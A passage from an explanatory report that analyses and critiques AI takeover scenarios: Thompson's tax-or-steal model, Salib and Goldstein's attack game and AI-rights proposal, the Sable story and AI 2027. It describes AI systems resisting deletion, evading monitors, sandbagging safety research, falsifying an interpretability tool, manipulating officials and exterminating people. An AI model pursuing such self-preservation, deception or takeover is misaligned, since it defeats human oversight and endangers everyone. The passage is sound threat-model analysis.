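An equivalent condition is δ(*T* − *s*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* − *T*. The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI would gain this year by stealing, and the left-hand side is what it would lose in all later years, discounted to the present.

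Thompson gives no figures, but if, for example, *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 5, the AI taxes when δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 300 to it and stealing 145, while at δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105.

An AI with a δ of 0.74 is not especially patient, since it would accept 74 tonnes of zinc today instead of 100 tonnes next year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AI systems care only about the short term so that they will be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. A short-sighted AI that became very powerful anyway would have more reason to plunder.

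But an AI that expects to live forever could still have a low δ, because δ also depends on what else it could do with the zinc. If it could double its holdings every year by investing them, a tonne next year would be worth only half a tonne now, and with these figures it would steal. An AI that expected a rival to overthrow it soon would also have reason to take what it could now. Such high returns and threats from rivals both seem most likely early on, while AI systems are growing quickly and none has a secure lead.

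### When people are not worth taxing

The result also depends on *s* being smaller than *T*, as Thompson assumes. He does not consider the opposite case, so this report adds it as a test of his model. Suppose *S* is still 100 and *T* is still 30, but *s* is 40, so that the AI gets more each year from the property it has seized than it could have collected by taxing the former owners. Stealing then brings in 100 instead of 30 in the first year and 40 instead of 30 in every later year, so it beats taxing at every δ. For taxing to match stealing, the formula would require a δ of at least 70/60, or about 1.17, but δ is always below 1.

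An AI could gain by replacing human miners with robots even if the robots were no better at mining. If a mine yields 50 a year and the miners must keep 20 to stay alive and have a reason to work, the AI can tax at most 30. Robots that dig out the same 50 but cost 10 a year to run would leave it with 40. A patient AI would be more willing than an impatient one to spend money developing those robots, so the patience that protects people in Thompson's model could eventually lead it to make human workers unnecessary.

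At *s* = 20, the AI still taxes humans if its patience, δ, is at least 0.875. Once *s* reaches 30, it doesn't tax them however patient it is. Thompson's optimistic result therefore holds only while taxing humans is worthwhile for the AI.

Even then, people's lives could be grim. Thompson compares the taxing AI to a rational autocrat and accepts that it might be a slave owner that provides food, health care and education when these raise output. He thinks it might also commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, as some rulers have done, to encourage people to produce more. But people would have no power to enforce that commitment, so they would be alive but permanently disempowered. The model also treats humanity as a single producer, so it leaves out that an owner interested only in output would have no reason to feed people who consume more than they produce.

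### One chance to take

In the fourth case, the AI gets only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs want the same zinc and none has a secure claim to it. It has no later production to protect, so it has no reason to tax. Humans move first. The AI steals any large surplus they produce, but if they produce only enough for themselves, it has little to steal and must pay in advance to get more. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

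Let *E* now be the value of the zinc the AI would buy, and *I* what it could gain by ignoring humans and doing something else. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies *E* by a discount factor β. It pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*. With *E* = 20 and *I* = 15, β has to be at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people and leaves them at subsistence. If the AI pays, people deliver what they promised, because otherwise it would take what little they had.

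An AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, but it can take the mine, the land around it and the power station that supplies it. A refusal to work is a threat only if the AI needs human workers. Thompson also changes his assumptions about payoffs. When people produce little, he ranks stealing from them above trading with them in the third case, and below it in the fourth.

Humans wouldn't necessarily be safe if an AI ignored them, since waste heat from its industry could still do great damage. Thompson suggests that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit this damage, but it is hard to see what they would pay with, since such an AI doesn't rely on anything they make.

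Thompson concludes from the four cases that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, occurs only if three conditions hold at once: humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future. This follows from his assumptions, but the example with *s* = 40 shows that the third condition is unnecessary once people are no longer worth taxing. The second may also matter little, because an AI that does well with the mines alone has no reason to mind if the miners leave.

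### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Thompson expects humans to stay worth taxing because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others by spending time on it, even if others would do it better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might leave zinc to humans for the same reason, since its processing power would be worth more on problems such as interstellar engineering.

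The principle is sound, but it guarantees only that some price exists at which both sides gain, and that price may be too low to live on. Suppose a robot can do a person's daily work for one kilowatt-hour of energy, including the energy needed to build and maintain it. The AI will then pay the person at most the equivalent of one kilowatt-hour a day, while a human body needs about 2.4 in food energy. A worker with no other income would be better off with the job than without it but would still starve. People who owned land or shares could live partly on those, as long as their ownership was secure.

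The textbook case also assumes that each side keeps what it has. Alice cannot knock down Betty's house to build a bigger office. An AI that could do the equivalent would compare the value of a person's work with the value of everything that person uses up.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are more careful about this than Thompson. They point out that an AI can copy itself, so it will probably run short of something other than time. If it runs short of energy, which people also need, they accept that it would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful if it runs short of computer chips. People can live without advanced chips, and any human work that saved an hour of computing would be very valuable to the AI. In exchange, it could offer things it can easily spare, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine.

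However, a chip shortage might not last, because the AI could build more chip factories. These need energy, land and materials, so the AI would then be competing with people for them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by developing fusion reactors, but enough reactors would heat the planet. Comparative advantage could keep people employed for a long time, but whether they could live on their wages depends on what the AI is short of, which may change quickly.

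### Why both sides might strike first

Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on an earlier period, when AI systems have some chance of defeating humanity but could also lose. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it. The developer has good reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 80% is worth much more than one whose goals overlap by 40%. The AI can foresee this. If it resists, police and soldiers will probably side with the owner, so it has reason to disable everyone who might step in. Each side also has reason to make its attack final, because an opponent that survived could recover and strike back.

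Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack or ignore the other.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack in this prisoner's dilemma and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given each of them 3,000.

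Only the order of the numbers matters, and that order depends on attackers having the advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. This game would not apply to an AI that its developer could reliably switch off, because that AI would gain nothing by attacking.

Threats of punishment don't help, since the AI already expects deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but it would be fragile. It would have to leave an obedient AI with more than the 1,000 it could get from war, and leave humans with more than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. This is possible if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to humans, but not if it is worth only 3,999, because the two sides together need more than 4,000. Humans could also take the right away later, and the AI would know that.

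### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue because otherwise people could bargain by threatening to destroy it.

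In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, and the two sides can keep trading.

This count ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but this is wrong for a sufficiently impatient AI. If each deal is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3 / (1 − *d*). At *d* = 0.99 that is 300, so no number of deals would reach 5,000. The total passes 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994, which requires little patience if each deal takes a second but a great deal if each takes months. The useful comparison is between the value of a year's trade and the value of everything an attacker could seize.

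More seriously, the model treats the 5,000 as a final total, but an AI that seized the world's factories would go on producing with them. If it earned even 4 a round from what it had taken, the total from trading at 3 a round would never catch up. Thompson's model has the same weakness, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in the long run if human work loses its value to AIs.

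War also remains possible when trade is worth more than 5,000, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. If long-run trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade is above one in six. If trade is worth only 5,500, that chance has to be above two in three. This is partly why Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early. Humans could exploit AI systems while they are still weak, so granting them rights then would be convincing evidence that humans intended to cooperate.

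Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite studies finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these are groups of humans who have similar abilities and can expect to keep needing one another, so the studies are weak evidence of how an AI would treat people if it expected to need them less every year.

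Owning property would also make an AI more powerful. It could trade peacefully for years while buying computers, weapons and political influence, then attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is practically certain in their model if AIs have no rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it. They would also forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and suggest building a system that could cripple chip production if an AI tried to take over.

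That reply depends on the assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. If humans could easily have retrained or switched off the AI, giving it property would create a new danger. Delaying a war could also be harmful, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that humans might have had some chance in an early war but none in a later one. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that supports the idea, concedes that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment "appears risky and would likely be very unpopular".

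It may also be hard to find the AI that broke a contract. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that a fine on the wrong one will not deter the culprit. They propose "algorithmic corporations", run by AIs and owned by humans. Each would hold its own money and computing power, and every official action would carry a digital certificate identifying the corporation. The AIs in charge would have good reason to keep out systems with other goals, because those systems might waste the corporation's money or get it fined. Arbel and colleagues also expect corporations that profit from trade to help stop any that turn violent.

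The human owner of such a corporation could, however, take all its assets as dividends and close it down. Arbel and colleagues think owners might prefer to pay a successful AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. But an AI that depended on its owner's goodwill would still have reason to fear losing everything, and that fear is why the AI attacks in Salib and Goldstein's game. To remove it, the law would have to protect the AI's earnings from its owner, which would give humans less control over how the AI used them.

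## Sable: Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction story

An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but only until machines can do their work. In three chapters in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) tell the story of an AI that plans around this. A fictional company, Galvanic, builds Sable, which escapes, starts a pandemic, takes over more and more of the world's work and finally causes human extinction. The story shows how MIRI's general argument for AI catastrophe, presented in the first part of the book, might look in practice.

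### A sixteen-hour run

Sable has a long-term memory and does most of its reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. It also thinks better the more computers it runs on, a property that Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's figures. Galvanic gives Sable a set of hard mathematical problems and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that most AI systems use. If each chip produces a hundred lists of numbers per second, the total is

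100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹²,

or more than a trillion. Even if each list were worth only one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need at least 14,000 years to think them all.

Galvanic's training rewards Sable for success and gives it no harmful goal, but Sable also picks up tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, probe the limits of every problem and never waste a scarce resource. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the book's website, describes these tendencies as the beginnings of strange preferences that no one intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but left them wanting many other things, including ice cream and contraception. As with Bostrom's paperclip maker, the danger doesn't depend on which goal the AI ends up with.

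Galvanic uses a smaller AI to check Sable's reasoning for forbidden plans, and the company's safeguards against escape have all worked on earlier models. During the run, however, Sable thinks so much about how to think that its concepts drift away from the ones the safeguards can recognise, and an alarm that should sound does not. Sable now realises that it would do better if it improved itself and escaped supervision. It solves some of the problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, unproved, because a proof would attract attention. It also thinks in ways that will make its next round of training strengthen the aims it wants later versions to have.

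Yudkowsky and Soares explain why safeguards might fail on unfamiliar ideas, but this part of the story relies heavily on Sable's intelligence. Sable has to predict how its own thoughts will affect its training, with little chance to practise. It still depends on Galvanic for chips, electricity and the decision to release a version of it.

### Money, computers and helpers

In Scott Alexander's (2025) retelling in *Book Review*, Galvanic plans to release only a much weaker system to the public, but that system inherits Sable's wish to escape. The least supervised copies find one another and begin to plot. Some steal the full version of Sable from Galvanic, while others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers to run it on. Sable then has a large, unmonitored copy to coordinate the rest. It also has human helpers, some of whom believe that Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love.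 It spends its resources on robot factories and biological laboratories. It quietly sabotages rival AI companies and interferes with Galvanic's work so that the company's new models turn out as Sable wants.

There is some precedent for an AI raising money. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats the book's example of a language model that asked its audience on X to pay for a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The example shows that people will give money to an AI that asks openly, but it is weak evidence that an AI could steal a fortune and build laboratories undetected. In the story, intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this hard to believe.

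Sable could now try to kill everyone with a disease, but then nobody would maintain the data centres and it would soon stop running. It could also try to make itself far more intelligent, but it isn't sure the result would share its goals. Sable has the same alignment problem as Galvanic, and needs more computing power to solve it.

### The pandemic

Sable gets people to hand over that computing power by making them ill. It releases an engineered virus that seems to cause only a mild cold but gives its victims several kinds of cancer about a month later. AI researchers are the first targets, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. People desperate for treatments give Sable enormous amounts of computing power to find them. They also put barely supervised AI systems to work across the economy to make up for the lost labour. The virus keeps changing, so people keep needing new treatments,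 and society can just about hold together if it adopts AI as fast as possible.

The pandemic therefore brings Sable resources without a fight and gives people a strong reason not to switch it off. But Sable has to keep the pandemic within narrow limits. The power stations would stop if the virus killed too many people too quickly, while a lasting cure would end the emergency and give people time to ask where the virus came from. Yudkowsky and Soares assume Sable is skilled enough to manage this, with help from a specialised biomedical system that it has built to follow its orders. No one has ever controlled an epidemic so precisely for years.

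### How the story ends

Sable needs people until machines can do all the physical work. In Alexander's retelling, it eventually gets enough chips to solve its own alignment problem and become a superintelligence. By then it either has enough automated factories and humanoid robots to keep its computers running, or it invents molecular machines that can build whatever it needs. After that it has no reason to hide. It might kill people directly, or expand its industry until they die from a side effect such as waste heat.

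In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess at what physics allows. The technologies they list include artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, a toxin carried by drones smaller than insects, and industry that boils the oceans for cooling. Stars become fuel, and the story extends hundreds of millions of years ahead to a possible meeting with aliens. They admit they can't predict the exact technologies, but they are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits.

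The earlier chapters rely on things that already exist, such as rented computers, stolen money and lonely people, but the ending relies on molecular machines that nobody has built. If those machines were impossible, Sable would need robots that could mine ore, make chips and repair power lines. It would probably depend on people for much longer, giving them more time to work out what had caused the pandemic.

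### A version closer to current AI

AI in Context, the video channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute film. The charity's *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the film's sources and several critiques of the book. Some of the film's changes only save time. For instance, it shortens the mathematics test, and the pandemic no longer comes in several waves.

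Other changes make Sable more like a scaled-up version of an existing language model. It reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, rather than as a single mind spread over 200,000 chips. It also adjusts its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) directly, whereas in the book it influences Galvanic's training. AI in Context wanted to show that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in design.

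These changes make some of Sable's steps harder. An AI that reasons in words leaves a record people can read, unless it learns to keep its plans out of that record. Separate copies also have to communicate before they can cooperate. The film's Sable doesn't depend on a new invention, but its developers have more chances to catch it.

### One route among many

Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to believe the details of the Sable story. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they write that every detail in a story about the future is a chance for it to be wrong. They add that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but they had no room for them. They think human extinction is much easier to predict than how it would happen. Similarly, someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves it will make.

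Yudkowsky and Soares suggest three other ways the story could begin. Researchers might make a breakthrough in memory or in learning from less data. Progress might stall for years until somebody found a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem as it came up, until one day AI systems could cut humans out if they worked together. However the story began, the AI would still have to avoid being stopped and learn to manage without human labour, so an obstacle to either could block many routes at once.

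The chess comparison has limits too. People are sure that Stockfish will win because it has played many games under fixed rules, with equal forces on each side. Nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, and humans would start with nearly all the resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of details that would seem absurd in fiction, just as a description of social media would have confused someone in 1925. They also slowed events down to keep them believable. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have let them skip most of the story. This is a good reason not to judge their whole argument by the story's weakest scene. But finding the story convincing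 isn't much evidence for the argument either, because they chose its events partly for being easy to believe.

*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Galvanic its precautions so that readers wouldn't blame Sable's success on an unusually reckless company. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful. Yet in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* they concede that the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity in general, is "one of the weakest points in the story". If Galvanic had noticed how often Sable schemed to escape, it could have connected fewer chips or stopped altogether. The point of no return, in their view, comes when the company carries on despite the warning signs.

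### A sudden jump and an unsuspecting world

Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, objects most to the parallel scaling technique. It lets a single AI go from safe to dangerous almost at once, whereas he expects many competing systems to improve over several years. He complains that the technique seems designed to justify exactly the points on which Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more moderate researchers. He says they should spend more time defending such a jump if they think it is likely.

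Alexander also finds the hacking, the boyfriends and the secret copies unnecessary. He thinks companies would hand control of the economy to AI anyway, because it would make them money. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who thought people would never be careless enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet.

Clara Collier makes a similar complaint about the whole book in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argues that its case that extinction is nearly certain depends on AI passing quickly from below human ability to far above it, an idea that gets two sentences in the introduction. Responding to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on this. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, he and Soares say their best guess is that there is a threshold like the one separating humans from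 chimpanzees. They add that a story with many AIs improving gradually would be harder to write but would probably end the same way.

Collier's criticism fits the start of the story better than the middle. Sable's escape depends on a jump in capability, because safeguards that had worked on every earlier model all fail in a single run. If progress were more gradual, a weaker system might well try to escape first and fail, and its developers could learn from the attempt. In the middle of the story, Sable holds back from rapid self-improvement when it first gets the chance and spends a long time gathering resources instead.

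Kraus points out that every obstacle Sable gets past is also a place where people could stop it. Researchers could refuse to continue with a system whose reasoning they can't read. AI companies and biological laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI monitors could check everything a more powerful system writes. By the time one system was ready to take over, there might be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help humans resist. Kraus finds it especially implausible that a society with AI as advanced as Sable could suffer years of plague without anyone suspecting an AI.

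Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*. They argue that if people blocked one method, a superintelligence would find another, perhaps founding a religion, but most likely something nobody today can foresee. This argument is stronger for a superintelligence than for Sable, which is much less capable during the stages when those defences would matter. AI Frontiers quotes the book's comparison of Sable to a "moderately genius human", though one that can copy itself and work around the clock. Better security might expose such a system or delay it for years.

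The same answer is open to the charge of unfalsifiability, made in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). If an unforeseeable method can always replace a blocked one, no improvement in security could count against the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares do say what would change the outcome, though. A company could avoid causing the disaster itself by backing off at the first few warnings, and the world could stop all companies from building superintelligence.

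### A probability for each way out

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated the probability of each way humanity might avoid disaster. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier ways having failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% |
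| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% |
| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

Multiplying the chances of failure gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6%. The blogger considers this optimistic by the standards of people who have studied the subject, and gives a further 8% or so to extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI.

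Bentham's Bulldog differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mostly in the two rows about goals and alignment. If someone does build a misaligned superintelligence, the remaining figures give a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of disaster. So Bentham's Bulldog mainly doubts that a system like Sable would be built.

The 60% chance of a shutdown rests on the idea that an AI wouldn't go straight from harmless to unstoppable. Some earlier system would make a serious attempt and fail, and the public would react as it did to Chernobyl, when countries turned against nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make such clumsy mistakes. A weaker AI might, but they doubt that people would respond by stopping work on superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, for example, the leading companies might call for restrictions on everyone else and continue their own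 work. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a disaster that killed millions would make it politically impossible for them to continue.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a very small number. This can hide connections between the failures and leave out other paths to the same result. For instance, if ordinary training had failed to produce acceptable goals, that would suggest that alignment was harder than expected, so the 70% chance of success given to more sophisticated methods might be too high. Lowering it to 40% would double the total risk to 5.2%. Bentham's Bulldog did mean each figure to take the earlier failures into account, so the multiplication is valid, but Harms disputes whether the later chances of success were lowered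 enough. He credits Bentham's Bulldog with recognising that even the review's optimistic estimate, about one chance in forty, is an unacceptable danger.

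## AI 2027: a dated story of takeover through the economy

Unlike Sable, the AI systems in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) hardly need to escape from the company that built them, steal money or hide, because companies, investors and governments give them what they want. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the story with his colleagues by repeatedly asking what would happen next and drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. The story splits into two endings at a single committee vote, and in the "race" ending nearly everyone dies in 2030.

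### How Agent-4 gets its goals

The leading American AI company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. Chinese government spies and hackers steal one of its models in February 2027, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research, and by September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at this than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of progress every week.

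OpenBrain has written down the principles its models should follow in a document called the Spec. Training first gives a model the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The company then trains it to succeed at long, difficult tasks, which gradually distorts that character. The model's idea of honesty may narrow until convenient but misleading phrasing no longer counts as lying. It may also learn to gather information or impress people in order to be a better assistant. These start as instrumental goals, but reasoning back to their purpose every time uses computing power, so training gradually removes that step and the model comes to pursue them for their own sake.

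OpenBrain rewards honesty, but in most areas it can't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, because this happens all the time, but the copies as a group do.

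Kokotajlo and colleagues call this their best-guess speculation and acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what goals such systems would have. There is some precedent in a case where OpenAI caught one of its models cheating a grading system, partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. This supports the idea that training can reward appearances, but it is much weaker evidence that hundreds of thousands of copies would come to share a long-term plan against their developer.

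### Six votes to four

Agent-4 doesn't try to leave its data centre, because OpenBrain is going to let it design its own successor. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and this gets it caught. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some of that work, as if it had been using part of its ability to spoil the results. Tools that look inside the model also show it thinking about deception and takeover suspiciously often.

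Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, the researchers prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and humanity survives.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain changes the Spec slightly and does a little retraining, which makes the warning signs disappear. Like Sable, Agent-4 now faces the problem of building a more powerful system that shares its goals. Its goals are a jumble, and it can't tell which of them it endorses. So it puts the question off and builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats. Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any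 goal would seek resources, and in this story Agent-4 designs its successor to do so.

### Good advice and ordinary lobbying

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. Agent-5 gives the committee a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool passes every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also offers to design profitable products, improve power plants and help the military defeat China if the company gives it more freedom to act, and the committee agrees.

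By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress spend hours a day talking to Agent-5. Its advice is better than anyone else's, and people who refuse to use it lose to rivals who do. It slants its advice slightly to serve its own interests, arranges exchanges of favours between politicians, and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure it will get away with it.

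Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately leave out any power to hypnotise people with words. They write that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the step easier to believe, but Agent-5 also has influence that an ordinary lobbyist lacks, because it writes the tests of its own honesty and advises the military, Congress and the White House at the same time.

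Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup that December, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off. It would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually gain in space by waiting a few years, but it might lose everything in a failed coup. In this scenario, patience only delays the attack until the AI is sure to win, whereas in Thompson's model it gives an AI a reason to let people keep producing.

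### Robots, a treaty and the end

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. China's AI makes the same argument to the Chinese government about America. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans everything and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month.

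China's AI has unsuitable goals of its own and recognises what Agent-5 is doing. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a single new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both peoples. The governments believe they have ended an arms race, but Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

The treaty protects each AI from being cheated because the replacement is gradual. If one side broke the agreement when 30% of its computers were already running Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30% as well as the entire other side. Salib and Goldstein worried that no court could enforce a promise of peace between humans and AIs, but in *AI 2027* the AIs find a way to enforce one between themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that nobody could do this today, since it requires giving a superintelligence exactly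 the goals that the treaty specifies.

For a while, most diseases can be cured, people receive a luxurious basic income, and early investors in the zones are trillionaires. But by early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand onto land where people live, despite the pollution. After building around them for about three months, it decides that they are too much of an impediment. It secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines.

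### When refusal stops being possible

Humans agree to almost every transfer of control in the story. OpenBrain gives up control of its research because DeepCent is close behind, officials rely on Agent-5 because its advice is good, generals accept its weapons because they fear China, and investors fund the zones to get rich. The AI Futures Project lists this voluntary handover among the scenario's main lessons. People keep their legal titles and their incomes grow, but they lose control of what the factories make and where they are built.

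Each agreement also makes the next one harder to refuse. In October 2027 the committee could have stopped Agent-4 and given up only OpenBrain's lead. By late 2028 a government that wanted to stop would have to give up its best adviser, an economic boom and its defence against China. By 2029 everyone knows that the machines would win a fight.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. The zones do not exist yet, and people still own and operate nearly every factory, weapon and power station. The authors think that shutting Agent-5 down would probably work. The loss of control at that point therefore depends mainly on a political prediction, that nobody with the authority to stop Agent-5 will want to.

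Much of this prediction depends on fear of China. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects that an arms race with a Chinese company drives most of the plot. But the American leaders have some choice about whether to race. In November 2027, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to refuse because they think they are winning, though a different President might have accepted.

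The least explained part of the story is why Consensus-1 kills people. According to a footnote, if Earth is special to Agent-4, the machines can preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. Sparing people would then mostly delay the AI, as Christiano argued about indifferent AIs in general. Consensus-1 has already waited longer than most humans would have. The story doesn't describe what people do to get in its way, and it gives the AI a use for similar creatures. By 2035, Earth has engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves, and they sit in offices approving of the machines' work.

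### Could a robot economy double in a year?

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the economy of the zones could double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy. The world economy now takes around twenty years to double, and China's took less than ten during its fastest growth.

AI 2027 starts from the Second World War, when countries turned car factories into aircraft and tank factories. It assumes that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast, and calls this a reasonable but very uncertain guess. In the scenario, the converted factories then make robots, which build better factories.

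To estimate how fast this could go, they compare Tesla's Shanghai factory with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet. If it weighed as much per square foot, its total weight would be

365,000 × 4.5 / 2.77 ≈ 593,000 tons.

It makes about 750,000 two-ton cars a year, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in about five months.

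But a car factory can't make another car factory. It needs steel, batteries and chips from other plants, which depend on mines and power stations. If the whole chain weighed ten times as much as the factory (a made-up figure), it would need about four years to produce its own weight. Weight is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a ton of chip-making equipment is much harder to produce than a ton of car.

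Some living things grow faster. Certain plants and insects double in weeks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Physics therefore allows very fast copying, but that doesn't show anyone could soon build machines that do it, because algae grow from sunlight and simple nutrients, while a robot needs motors and processors. The estimates also assume that raw materials don't run out. Human mines supply the zones at first, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the AIs to find new sources later, perhaps by strip-mining the seabed.

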